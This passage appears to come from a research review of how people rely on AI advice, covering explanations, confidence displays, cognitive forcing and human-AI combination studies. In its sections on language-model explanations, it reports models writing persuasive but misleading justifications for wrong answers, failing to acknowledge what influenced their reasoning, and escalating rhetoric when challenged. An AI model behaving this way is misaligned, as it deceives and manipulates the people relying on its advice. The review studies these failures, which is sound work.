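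A 2026 mammography experiment had a more encouraging result when the AI's advice was wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps of the areas that most influenced the AI. In 30% of cases, the researchers secretly moved the AI's rating by one category. The radiologists sometimes saw the rating before making their own decision, to test automation bias, and sometimes after, to test anchoring.

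When the altered rating came first, radiologists followed it in 36.1% of readings without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. When it came second, they changed a correct first answer to match it in 33.9% without heatmaps and 17.2% with them. Automation bias fell most among the least experienced readers, from 41.7% to 20.0%. In the researchers' adjusted analysis, heatmaps reduced the odds of automation bias by 44%, less than the 62% implied by the raw counts.

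If the radiologists went through the three conditions in the order described, they had read every mammogram twice before they saw the heatmaps. The sessions were at least a month apart, but they may still have become better at the task or more suspicious of the AI. A group that read twice with the AI without heatmaps would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice.

The way the researchers created the errors may also have made them unusually easy to catch. They changed the AI's rating, but the heatmaps came from the AI's processing of the image. If they left the heatmaps unchanged, a reader could have become doubtful on seeing a mildly suspicious rating next to a heatmap with little highlighted. When an AI makes a genuine mistake, the rating and the heatmap come from the same faulty calculation and will often agree. The experiment therefore shows that heatmaps can help people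 catch a rating that doesn't fit the image, but it is weaker evidence about errors the AI would make on its own.

### Task, expertise and what a person can check

The kind of task also affects the results. Haag draws on cognitive fit theory, which holds that people do better when information comes in a form that suits their task. A counterfactual suits someone exploring how a result might change, but it adds mental work for someone who has to sort cases quickly. Cau and Spano cite a study of income predictions in which feature-based explanations tended to increase over-reliance on wrong predictions. They also cite a study of stock trading in which examples increased over-reliance more, at least when the AI was confident.

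Expertise can increase or reduce the benefit of an explanation. A novice has more to learn from one, because an expert may already have seen what it points to. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports an experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which annotated advice on chest X-rays clearly helped internal medicine and emergency physicians but helped radiologists only slightly. But an expert's knowledge could also help them spot a bad explanation. Cau and Spano cite work on predicting reoffending in which feature attributions helped people understand the model and judge when to trust it, provided they knew something about the subject.

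The 2024 chest X-ray experiment suggests how these effects can combine. When the advice was correct, boxes worked better than past X-rays for non-experts if the AI's stated confidence was high, and for experts if it was low. The researchers made the boxes less precise when the stated confidence was low, so it isn't clear which change mattered. Experts may have needed little help with the high-confidence cases, and may have been better able to use a less precise box on the others.

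Whether an explanation helps a person catch an error also depends on the kind of error. A loan officer can catch a mistyped income by checking it against a payslip, and can notice that a score depends on something irrelevant, as the students did with the snow. Both checks take less effort than assessing the application from scratch. But if the inputs are correct, the reasons are sensible and the applicant is an exception, the explanation won't reveal the error. When a classifier is fairly accurate and its data is clean, many of the remaining errors are probably of this kind.

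## Explanations written by language models

A heatmap or a list of contributions leaves the reader to work out why the marked features favour one answer, whereas a language model can write out the argument. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Martens and colleagues in which general users found a narrative more convincing than the SHAP values behind it in 93% of cases. The narratives also greatly improved people's understanding of the classifier, but did not affect whether they agreed with it.

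In that experiment, as in the German loan example, a separate classifier made the prediction and a language model only described it. In most of the experiments below, the same language model makes the prediction and explains it.

### Prose for any answer

SHAP values come from a calculation on the classifier, so the applicant's file and the score largely determine them. A language model, however, can write an explanation for any answer. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) reports that models asked to explain wrong answers often reframed the question or picked details that favoured the wrong answer, and that their explanations made it look correct. Agreement among the human raters was poor, so it is hard to say how many readers such explanations would convince. For the German applicant, a model could write a sensible explanation for refusing the loan,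 citing its length and the low balance, or for approving it, citing the good credit history.

An explanation's tone may not reflect how sure the model is. Marusich and colleagues changed one instruction to make GPT-4o write neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations. The language became more forceful, but the prediction stayed the same in 111 of 116 cases. A loan officer therefore can't infer from a confident paragraph that the score was far above the threshold.

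A language model's explanation may leave out what produced its answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) defines such an explanation as an account of why the answer is correct, which need not be why the model gave it. Some models write a "reasoning trace" before they answer, which looks more like a record of how they reached the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into the traces of three such models and collected 45,000 samples. The hints reliably changed the models' answers, so the traces do affect those answers. But when the researchers asked about the hints' influence, the models systematically failed to acknowledge it.

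### More reliance, little more accuracy

Marusich and colleagues tested their explanations on 320 online workers, who predicted either people's income bracket or whether students would pass a class. Each worker made 20 predictions with advice from GPT-4o, which was right between 67% and 76% of the time, depending on the data and the prompt. A quarter of the workers saw only the AI's prediction, and the rest also saw one of the three kinds of explanation. The text appeared word by word to discourage skimming.

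Accuracy did not measurably change as the explanations became more persuasive, though the researchers had expected it to fall. Workers followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with none. This increase was less certain with persuasive explanations and seemed to shrink with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off.

More reliance on an AI that is usually right should by itself raise accuracy a little. For yes/no decisions:

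change in accuracy = share of advice that is right × rise in following right advice − share that is wrong × rise in following wrong advice

If 70% of the advice is right and people follow all advice 5 percentage points more often, accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5, or 2 points. With 80 people per kind of explanation, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size. However, an exploratory analysis suggested that the rate at which workers followed the AI rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones. About 23% of the workers who read either kind of persuasive explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with 31% of the others, though this difference could be due to chance.

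Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, found a similar pattern in real work. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures, had to choose which of 48 health projects would advance to the next round. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, made 3,002 decisions, some without AI, some with only a recommendation from GPT-4, and some with a recommendation and a written rationale. With AI, evaluators were 19% more likely to make the decision it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection.

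AI recommendations led to better decisions than no AI, with or without rationales, but adding rationales increased compliance without further improving decisions. A later version of the paper, quoted in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, concludes that recommendations improve decisions only when given without rationales. Lane and colleagues also found signs that rationales may lead evaluators to reject more of the unconventional projects with high potential. Such projects are hard to score because nobody knows at this stage which will succeed.

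Less evidence exists on whether prose explanations of a separate classifier or forecasting model improve decisions. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, turned SHAP values for forecasts of household energy use into prose of a kind that had scored highly for plausibility and clarity. They tested it on two language models standing in for human readers. The prose did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and the researchers attributed a rise in confidence to the presence of text rather than its content. Because no people were tested, these results only suggest what to test on loan officers.

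### Reasoning traces and their summaries

A reasoning trace gives the reader more to inspect than a short rationale, but the extra text may not help. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten problems like those on a law-school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer, some saw a full trace before the answer, and some saw a summary of the trace next to the answer. Summaries increased trust but not performance. Full traces from a particularly wordy open-weight model lowered performance compared with the answer alone. People overestimated their own performance whichever version they saw.

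Reasoning traces may be hard to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that training on traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 improved a language model's accuracy more than the alternatives did, but people rated the R1 traces the least comprehensible and the most frustrating.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied readers who had little means of checking an answer. High-school graduates saw science and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges, along with DeepSeek R1's answers. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people, one of which saw arguments both for and against the AI's answer.

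Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The table also shows the share of wrong answers that people accepted, which follows from the other results because half the answers were right.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 47% | 54% |
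| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 42% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 44% | 56% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 44% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help them tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures support a weaker claim. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 5 points and of right answers by 14, so false trust fell. Full traces led to as many correct judgments as two-sided arguments. Two-sided arguments differed in that people accepted fewer wrong answers than they did with no explanation. Each group had only about 200 judgments, so even the gap between 54% and 60% could be chance.

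### Radiologists and used-car buyers

Prose explanations appeared to help specialists in one experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

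| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 25% to 31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. For the list, the column shows how often radiologists chose the first diagnosis when it was wrong. In this experiment, showing more alternatives did not make radiologists more critical. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses may look complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of others.

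Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Part of the difference probably came from better advice. GPT-4 got one more diagnosis in 20 right when asked to reason step by step, which alone could raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to 5 points. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often in both groups, so the reasoning did not clearly help them catch errors, although it did better than the list in this respect.

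Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the advice in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage in a statistical model that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it had no significant effect on the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Radiologists were right in 94.0% of these cases with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with little or no explanation. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out cases where the advice made a bigger difference. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so closer agreement with it would have raised their accuracy.

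*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, discussed earlier, shows the same effect of agreement more clearly. 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. Half saw only the model's overall verdict, and the others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details. Adding written explanations raised accuracy by 2.1 points for people who saw only the overall verdict and by 3.8 for those who saw all three.

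The AI gave the right advice on 75% of the cars. With explanations, people followed right advice 4.7 percentage points more often and wrong advice 2.3 points more often, though the second increase could be chance. By the earlier formula, accuracy should rise by 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or 2.9 points, which matches the average gain. The explanations were useful because the AI was usually right, and a general increase in agreement with an AI that was usually wrong would have lowered accuracy.

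The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two partial verdicts agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. Yet when people saw the verdicts agree, they overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% when they saw only the overall verdict. They may have taken the agreement as independent confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model. Seeing the verdicts disagree did not change how often people overrode wrong advice.

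### The revised "Persuasion Paradox"

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) changed its conclusion between versions. The first version, from April 2026, reported a "Persuasion Paradox". The August revision found that no single strategy works everywhere, and the November version keeps that conclusion.

In the first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they also saw an explanation, either a heatmap or prose. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose after the explanation. Taken alone, this result looks paradoxical, because the explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate.

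The second experiment compared four kinds of support on similar puzzles, with 20 students in each group. Cohen and colleagues measured error recovery, the share of wrong AI answers that people replaced with the right one. It was 16.2% (13 of 80) with prose and 37.5% (30 of 80) when people saw the AI's probability for each option. The four kinds of support did not differ significantly in error recovery (p = .055) or accuracy, but a result this close to the usual cutoff of .05 does not show that the formats work equally well. The prose and the probabilities also came from different models, so some of the gap may reflect which mistakes each model made.

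In the third experiment, 80 students answered law-school admission questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, and prose clearly did best:

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Agreement with right answers | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prose by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Prose by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

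The AI was right on 60% of the questions. These students agreed with its right answers more often, which accounts for 16 points of the 24-point gain over the bare answer (0.6 × 26.7). They also recovered from its wrong answers more often, which accounts for the other 8 (0.4 × 20). The gain therefore didn't come only from following the AI more often, and these students were the only group in this third experiment to beat the AI they worked with. However, the paper prints the same test statistic for recovery and for accuracy, probably through a copying error, so the significance of the recovery result is uncertain.

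The result also conflicts with the findings of Bansal and colleagues and Fernandes and colleagues that explanations did not improve accuracy on similar questions. ChatGPT-5 may have written better explanations than earlier models, and its explanations did outperform the expert ones, which came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. The students who saw only the AI's answer also scored poorly, below the AI itself, which left plenty of room for improvement. Each group had only 20 people, so repeating the experiment would be more useful than these guesses.

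### Whether the reader can check the text

Cohen and colleagues suggest that prose suits law questions because both the argument and the question are in words, so a reader can compare each step with the passage. A reader checking a paragraph about a visual puzzle has to translate it back into shapes. The experiments cannot confirm this explanation because the two tasks also used different models and explanations. It is consistent, however, with the account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations help when they make checking easier.

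The screening experiment offers further support. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier working paper on it by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, separates objective criteria, which evaluators could check against facts in the application, from subjective ones, which required personal judgment. On subjective criteria, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often with a rationale than without one. On objective criteria, the rationale made no significant difference. Evaluators whose mouse movements showed more engagement with the AI's objective reasons for rejection were also more likely to overrule it, especially when they had a rationale. Those evaluators may already have had doubts, so the extra attention may not have caused the overruling.

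Kim and colleagues tested whether giving people sources to check changes how much they rely on a language model's answers. In their experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model. Each person saw right and wrong answers, with and without explanations and with and without links to sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong answers.

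People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when there was no explanation. A reader can notice a contradiction without knowing anything about the subject, but this doesn't help when a wrong explanation is consistent. Kim and colleagues used contradictions that had occurred naturally in the models' responses, so those answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

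Readers' prior knowledge affects what they can check. Palod and colleagues found that traces and summaries seemed most helpful to people who were familiar with a problem, whereas two-sided arguments helped most when people doubted they could solve it. But expertise is not enough if the case lacks the evidence needed to check the advice. The participants in the used-car study had all bought or assessed cars and could see the photographs, but the explanations did not make them better at spotting wrong advice.

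Questioning a language model about its answer is a poor substitute for checking the facts of the case. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged a language model's analysis, it responded with stronger appeals to credibility, logic and emotion instead of reconsidering. A loan officer who asks a model to defend a refusal may therefore get a more persuasive argument but no new evidence about the applicant.

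The officer can check a narrative's facts against the application. If the bank shows the SHAP values alongside the text, the officer can also check the narrative's account of the classifier against them. This second check would have exposed the explanation in Pratama and Tseng's study that reversed the direction of three factors. An applicant who receives only the letter can check the loan length and the account balance, but not whether the classifier used them in the way the letter describes.

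## Procedures that reduce reliance errors

A loan officer may not check an explanation against the file, even when they could. Researchers have therefore tried changing when people see the AI's advice, what accompanies it and what they learn afterwards. In the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions meant to improve appropriate reliance did so in seven, made it worse in five and had no explicit effect in six.

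### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing interrupts people as they decide, so that they think the case through. Doctors already use forms of it, including checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions on online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it. Some workers had to choose before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion at once or had no AI.

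The AI overlooked the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing recovered less than half of the correct answers lost to wrong advice, and its three versions did not differ significantly. Overall accuracy barely changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, workers' accuracy fell from about 72% to about 67%, so forcing probably also made them reject some good advice.

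The workers found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a bank that chose the procedure its officers preferred might choose badly. On the harder task of finding both the ingredient and its best substitute, forcing significantly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Later tests have had mixed results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Asking people to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to their mental load. Asking how the result would change if a key step were different worked less well, although people thought it more helpful. Asking both questions may have worked no better than asking one, and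 may even have worked worse.

*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) reports that making people write their own response first did not reduce the harm from the AI's errors. People also relied on the AI more in tasks without this step, perhaps because they had found the step tiring. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

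One way to reduce over-reliance is to interrupt people only when they seem likely to accept the AI's advice too readily. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), forced pauses at moments of high trust reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Telling people with low trust that the AI was "thinking" did not fix under-reliance. A bank using this method would need to continually estimate each officer's trust in the AI.

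Designers can also withhold part of an explanation so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this on 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. As with the mazes described earlier, a full explanation makes the answer to both tasks easy to check, so there was little reason to withhold any of it.

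de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that researchers have mostly tested such steps within a single session. An officer who must enter a first answer on every application might, after a few months, enter anything to get to the label.

### Calibrated confidence

An AI's stated confidence could help people decide when to be careful, provided it is calibrated. Confidence here means the probability that the label is correct, so the label "grant" has 95% confidence for an applicant with a 5% risk of default. The AI is calibrated if about 80 of every 100 labels with 80% confidence are right, overconfident if only 65 are, and underconfident if 90 are.

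Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people which city a photograph showed. They answered, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but the confidence it displayed differed.

| Average confidence shown | Adoption rate for the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points | People who noticed the mismatch |
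|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 | 29% |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 | n/a |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 | 26% |

When the AI's confidence was 10 points too high or too low, people's accuracy fell by around 5 points, and most of them didn't notice the problem. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on each practice answer. About three-quarters then recognised the problem. They followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice, but they also came to distrust its predictions and rejected more of its correct advice. Their results did not improve significantly.

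Li and colleagues matched only the AI's average confidence to its accuracy. An AI that is right 70% of the time would pass the same test if it gave 70% confidence for every photograph, but users couldn't tell from that which answers to doubt. To be useful, confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

People have to weigh the AI's confidence against their own, which may be just as inaccurate. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) found that showing the AI's confidence lowered over-reliance, raised under-reliance and left performance unchanged. People whose confidence poorly matched their accuracy tended to rely on the AI less appropriately, which suggests that helping people judge their own accuracy might improve reliance more than showing them the AI's confidence.

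### Sending doubtful cases to people

A bank can instead use confidence to decide which applications an officer sees. Suppose a calibrated classifier labels 1,000 applications, and an officer working alone would be right on 70% of any group. These numbers are invented:

| Classifier's confidence | Applications | Classifier's errors | Officer's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 30 | 180 |
| 80% | 300 | 60 | 90 |
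| 60% | 100 | 40 | 30 |

The classifier alone makes 130 errors. If the bank sends the officer every application below 70% confidence, the total falls to 120 (30 + 60 + 30). With a threshold of 90%, the officer gets 400 applications and the total rises to 150. The bank should therefore set the threshold where the classifier's confidence equals the officer's accuracy on the same cases. That accuracy may be lower than 70%, since applications with low classifier confidence may also be hard for people.

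Routing depends heavily on calibration. If the classifier gives 95% confidence to 600 applications but is right on only 85% of them, it makes 90 errors instead of 30, and no officer sees any of them.

An AI that gives no advice on some cases may also keep people attentive to its advice on the rest. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that experts who received continuous advice gradually accepted less of it, whereas experts whose AI sometimes abstained kept accepting it and more often reached the right final answer. Non-experts did not benefit. In the tasks used to measure this, accepting the advice was never harmful, so the experiment can't show whether abstention also makes experts more likely to follow wrong advice.

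### Second opinions

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked online workers to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of them. Some workers also saw another person's judgment. In an experiment with 428 people, these second opinions reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. People also took longer to decide. A follow-up with 516 people produced similar results whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI.

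Some of these opinions were poor. In one group, the second opinion agreed with the AI on only about six of the 20 reviews. It was therefore right on at most about 11, counting the six where it agreed and the five the AI got wrong. Much of the disagreement was on reviews the AI got right, and Lu and colleagues think this limited the benefit.

They then let people choose whether to see a second opinion. Among those who asked for at least one, over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. The researchers compared these people with similar people who never saw a second opinion, but did not randomly assign who asked, so this result is less certain than the others.

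### Feedback and training

People can learn how far to trust an adviser if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an AI assistant argued for an answer to each question. When people learned the correct answers, they adjusted to its reliability. Without that feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded people 89% of the time, compared with 90% for one that had been right four times.

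Lenders may wait years for feedback on how a loan turned out, and never get it for applicants they refuse. A bank could let officers practice on old loans with known outcomes, but those cases would include only approved applicants.

General training about AI is less dependable. Lu and colleagues note that such training has helped only people with certain characteristics. The tutorial on logic questions described earlier even made some people worse at using the AI.

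### Whether the combination beats either alone

All these procedures assume that a person should make the decision with the AI's advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested that assumption by pooling 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations.

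| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People did better with the AI's help than alone, but on average the human and AI together scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of the two working alone. Neither explanations nor displayed confidence changed this significantly. Combinations did worse on decisions (−0.27) than on creative work such as writing (+0.19), though the gain on creative work could be due to chance.

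Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks from one study. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still less than the AI alone. On bird photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People's habit of discounting advice probably contributes too, since it reduces their accuracy most when the AI is more accurate than they are.

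The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Today's AI systems are much stronger than the ones tested, and more tasks now belong in the last row of the table. The average of −0.23 is also a poor guide to any particular task, because results varied enormously. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro recommends that organisations run their own randomised comparisons of people, AI and the combination, because organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have.

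Berger, Burton and colleagues object that most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, 2026, a reply first posted in December 2025). A typical experiment had a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies in the meta-analysis gave such feedback in any condition.

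When people had both explanations and feedback, human-AI combinations scored 0.30 standard deviations above the better of the human or the AI alone. With explanations but no feedback, they scored 0.31 below. The reason may be that people need feedback to learn which explanations accompany wrong answers. But the positive figure is based on only 24 effect sizes, with an uncertainty range of −0.18 to 0.48. No study had randomly varied whether people got feedback, so other differences between the studies might explain the gap. Berger, Burton and colleagues say such experiments are still needed, and acknowledge that people learn much less from late or noisy feedback.

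### Collecting judgments separately

Another approach hides the AI's answer from the person and combines their judgments by a rule. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied one such rule, the hybrid confirmation tree, in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides between them.

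The researchers simulated this procedure using ten existing data sets with 41,809 human choices, calculating what it would have produced for every possible pair of people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions in colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and false headlines, classifying reviews and predicting re-arrest. The procedure was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45 points. It needed 1.20 to 1.49 human judgments per case, depending on how often the person and the AI disagreed.

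It also did better than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two, and worse in three. All three were on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51% of the time, so a second person was close to guessing and couldn't settle a disagreement.

The gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who saw the AI's advice switched to it in only 34% of these cases, whereas the second person independently agreed with the AI in 71%. The tree did worse when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. People who saw the advice kept their right answer 80% of the time, but the second person agreed with the first only 47% of the time, probably because people often get the same cases wrong as an AI does.

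Applied to the hundred loan applications from earlier, these rates give the following result:

accuracy = both right + AI's right answers upheld + officer's right answers upheld = 58 + (0.71 × 22) + (0.47 × 12) = 79%

That is slightly better than the 78% the officer achieved with advice but still below the classifier's 80%, and it takes 134 human judgments instead of 100. More generally, if all the judgments were independent and each officer were right 70% of the time, the tree would beat the classifier alone only if the classifier's accuracy were below about 84%. For a stronger classifier, routing would need fewer human judgments and probably be more accurate.

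The choice of second person matters a great deal. When the weakest third of decision-makers had one of the strongest third as tiebreaker, they gained 17 points over working with AI advice. A bank could reserve its senior officers for disagreements. But the people in these data sets didn't know anyone would check their answers, and officers who did know might take less care.

### Reducing one error by increasing the other

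Berger, Analytis and colleagues distinguish how readily people accept advice from how well they choose when to accept it, as do Guo and colleagues. A procedure that changes only how readily people accept advice reduces either over-reliance or under-reliance but increases the other. Second opinions shown on every case, displayed confidence and warnings about an overconfident AI all reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that cognitive forcing does the same. The confirmation tree does the reverse, letting through more of the AI's right answers but also more of its wrong ones.

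Richer displays can also lead people to follow advice more often, whether it is right or wrong. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people followed right advice 67.8% of the time with the plainest display and 77.4% with the richest. They overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time with the plainest display and 35.4% with the richest, though this drop could be due to chance.

As with written explanations, the net effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. In the meal experiment, forcing gained about 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right:

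change in accuracy = (0.25 × 19) − (0.75 × 5) = +1 point

The same shifts would lower accuracy by 2.6 points with an AI that was right 90% of the time, and would leave accuracy unchanged with one that was right about 79% of the time. A hospital might still accept lower accuracy if following a wrong label harmed patients much more than rejecting a right one.

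## From trust to adoption

A bank gains little from well-designed advice if its officers stop using the system after a month. Deciding to adopt a system is separate from deciding to rely on its advice, and people may decide whether to adopt it before they have seen any of its output.

### What makes people start using a system

Researchers have long explained why people adopt technology by two beliefs, that it will be useful and that it will be easy to use. These beliefs form the core of the Technology Acceptance Model, which Li, Lai and Wang (2025) describe in *From Tools to Agents*. *Human Technology Interaction in Generative AI*, a review of 69 publications, found that both are still central to the adoption of generative AI. Trust also matters because people have to guess how often a system will be wrong and how much its mistakes will harm them.

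Suppose a loan officer can choose whether to have an AI summarise each application. The summary saves 20 minutes of reading and takes 5 minutes to check. The officer finds any error when checking, and it then takes 30 minutes to fix.

expected gain = time saved − time to check − (chance of an error × time to repair it)

An officer who expects one summary in three to be wrong still saves 20 − 5 − 10 = 5 minutes per application. This officer hardly trusts the AI but has good reason to use it. Now suppose checking can't reveal the errors, and each one adds 600 minutes of work later. Using the AI then saves time only if fewer than 1 summary in 30 is wrong, so the officer needs to trust it a great deal.

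The calculation applies only to people who can choose whether to use the AI. If the bank requires officers to use it, their distrust won't show in the usage log, but they may read the whole file anyway and lose the time the AI was meant to save. They may also object to the AI for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Confronting and alleviating AI resistance in the workplace* lists job insecurity and threats to people's identity among the explanations researchers have proposed for resistance.

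When a public agency buys a system to sort benefit claims, the managers who sign the contract have to either trust what the supplier says about it or test it. A trial on the agency's own past cases can replace much of that trust. The caseworkers and claimants may have had no say in the purchase, so it isn't evidence that either group trusts the system.

### Giving up on a model after seeing it err

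*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is the best-known research on why people refuse a useful system. In its first experiment, 361 people acted as business-school admissions officers and predicted how well past students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Before the paid round, some participants made 15 practice predictions and learned the right answers, some saw the model's predictions and the right answers, some did both, and some did neither.

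Participants then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students. The choice applied to the whole round, so the experiment measured something closer to adoption than to reliance in a single case. The model was the better choice, since its predictions were off by about 22 percentile points on average and the participants' by about 27.

Most people who hadn't seen the model's predictions chose the model. Those who had seen them chose it much less often, even though most people who saw both the model's predictions and their own had seen the model do better. Seeing their own larger errors did not discourage people from relying on their own judgment in the same way. Dietvorst and colleagues called this reluctance to use the model algorithm aversion.

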